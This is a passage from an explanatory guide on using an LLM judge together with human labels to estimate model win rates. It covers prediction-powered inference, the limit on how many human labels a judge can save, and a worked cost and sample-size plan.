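Correcting for the judge's error rates is less precise here than ignoring the judge altogether, because the correction uses the human labels only to measure the judge's errors and discards the finding that people preferred Y on 46% of those prompts. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than this correction in large samples. In their simulations, it also had less bias and more efficient confidence intervals.

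Lee and colleagues prefer the error-rate formula because it still works when the labelled sample has a different share of wins from the full prompt set. If an evaluator deliberately labels 100 of Y's wins and 100 of its losses, untuned prediction-powered inference gives about 47.3%, while the error-rate formula still gives 46%. This advantage requires the judge to have the same error rates in both sets, which is doubtful if the labelled answers are unusual in other ways. An evaluator who can choose what to label should draw the prompts at random and use tuned prediction-powered inference.

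### How many human labels a judge can save

The number of human labels a judge can save depends on the correlation, ρ, between its verdicts and the human ones. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no unbiased method of combining a random sample of human labels with a judge's yes-or-no verdicts can make each human label worth more than 1 / (1 − ρ²) human labels used alone. Tuned prediction-powered inference reaches this limit when judge verdicts are plentiful.

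If a judge is no better than the model it judges, meaning that its agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the model's score, then ρ² can't exceed 0.5. The judge can then save at most half the human labels, however many verdicts it gives.

A judge's high agreement with the truth doesn't guarantee that it reduces the number of human labels needed. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. A judge that approves every answer is right 90% of the time, but it saves no human labels because its verdicts don't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. A judge that rejects all ten wrong answers and ten of the correct ones is also right 90% of the time, but its ρ² is 0.44, which makes each human label worth about 1.8 labels used without the judge.

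The same weakness can reverse a ranking if nobody corrects the judge's verdicts. Suppose a judge grades yes-or-no questions against its own answers, and every candidate correctly answers all the questions the judge does, plus some others. Better candidates then differ from the judge more often and score lower. In a less extreme case, Dorner and colleagues graded a multiple-choice test against Llama 3 70B's answers, 79% of which were correct, and the order of the ten best models changed substantially.

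Their condition fits tests of correctness better than pairwise win rates. A model that wins half its comparisons has a score of 50%, and most judges agree with people more often than that, so the limit of two doesn't automatically apply. If the judge recognises wins and losses equally well, the formula gives these values for a win rate of 50%:

| Agreement with people, without ties | What 100 human labels are worth |
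|---|---|
| 70% | 119 |
| 80% | 156 |
| 85% | 196 |
| 90% | 278 |
| 95% | 526 |

GPT-4 agreed with people on only about 70% of MT-Bench votes between closely matched models, so the saving in human labels would be small for the comparisons that need the most labels. Dorner and colleagues calculated the limit on this saving for each of the six models on MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge. The limit was below a factor of two for every model, though close to two for some.

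Larger savings are possible when judging is much easier than answering, or when the judge is much stronger than the model. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four. This helps evaluators of open-weight models, because they can usually find a proprietary judge stronger than any of their candidates. Using a judge that gives probabilities instead of verdicts also helps a little.

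### Deciding how many prompts and labels to buy

1. **Choose the smallest difference that matters.** A company might decide that a new model is worth the trouble of switching only if people prefer it on at least 55% of prompts.

2. **Calculate the number of human labels needed without a judge.** With 384 prompts the margin is 5 points, but a model with a true win rate of 55% would still miss significance half the time. To detect it 80% of the time takes (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05², or 784 labels. A true win rate of 52% would take 4,900.

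3. **Run a pilot.** People and the judge both compare the two models on about 100 random prompts. The evaluator calculates ρ² from the results and counts the pilot's labels towards the total.

4. **Calculate the saving.** With ten judge-only prompts for every labelled one, the evaluator gets about 91% of the possible reduction in variance, so going much further gains little. The number of labels is then 784 × (1 − 0.91ρ²).

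5. **Compare the costs, then collect the labels.** The evaluator draws the labelled prompts at random and calculates the interval by resampling prompts.

For the company in this example, the pilot could lead to any of these plans:

| Agreement in the pilot | ρ² | Human labels | Judge-only prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | – | 784 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.16 | 670 | 6,700 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 528 | 5,280 |
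| 90% | 0.64 | 328 | 3,280 |

A pilot of 100 prompts measures agreement only to within about 8 points, so it is sensible to plan for a somewhat worse judge than the pilot suggests.

The judge doesn't always save money. The MT-Bench study paid its raters about 50 cents per vote, so 784 labels cost $392. At 80% agreement, the judge saves 256 labels, or $128. Its 5,808 verdicts, including those on the labelled prompts, would cost about $6 at the price Soumik paid for Gemini 2.5 Flash and $87 at the price for Claude Sonnet 4. At 70% agreement, the judge saves only $57 on labels, less than the $111 the Claude verdicts would cost. Labels from doctors or lawyers cost far more, so even a small reduction in their number covers the cost of the judge.

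The number of available prompts may limit an evaluation more than money does. A company with 800 real user requests can have people judge nearly all of them, in which case an automatic judge adds almost nothing. If the win rate's confidence interval still includes 50%, the company can call the result a tie and choose the cheaper or faster model.
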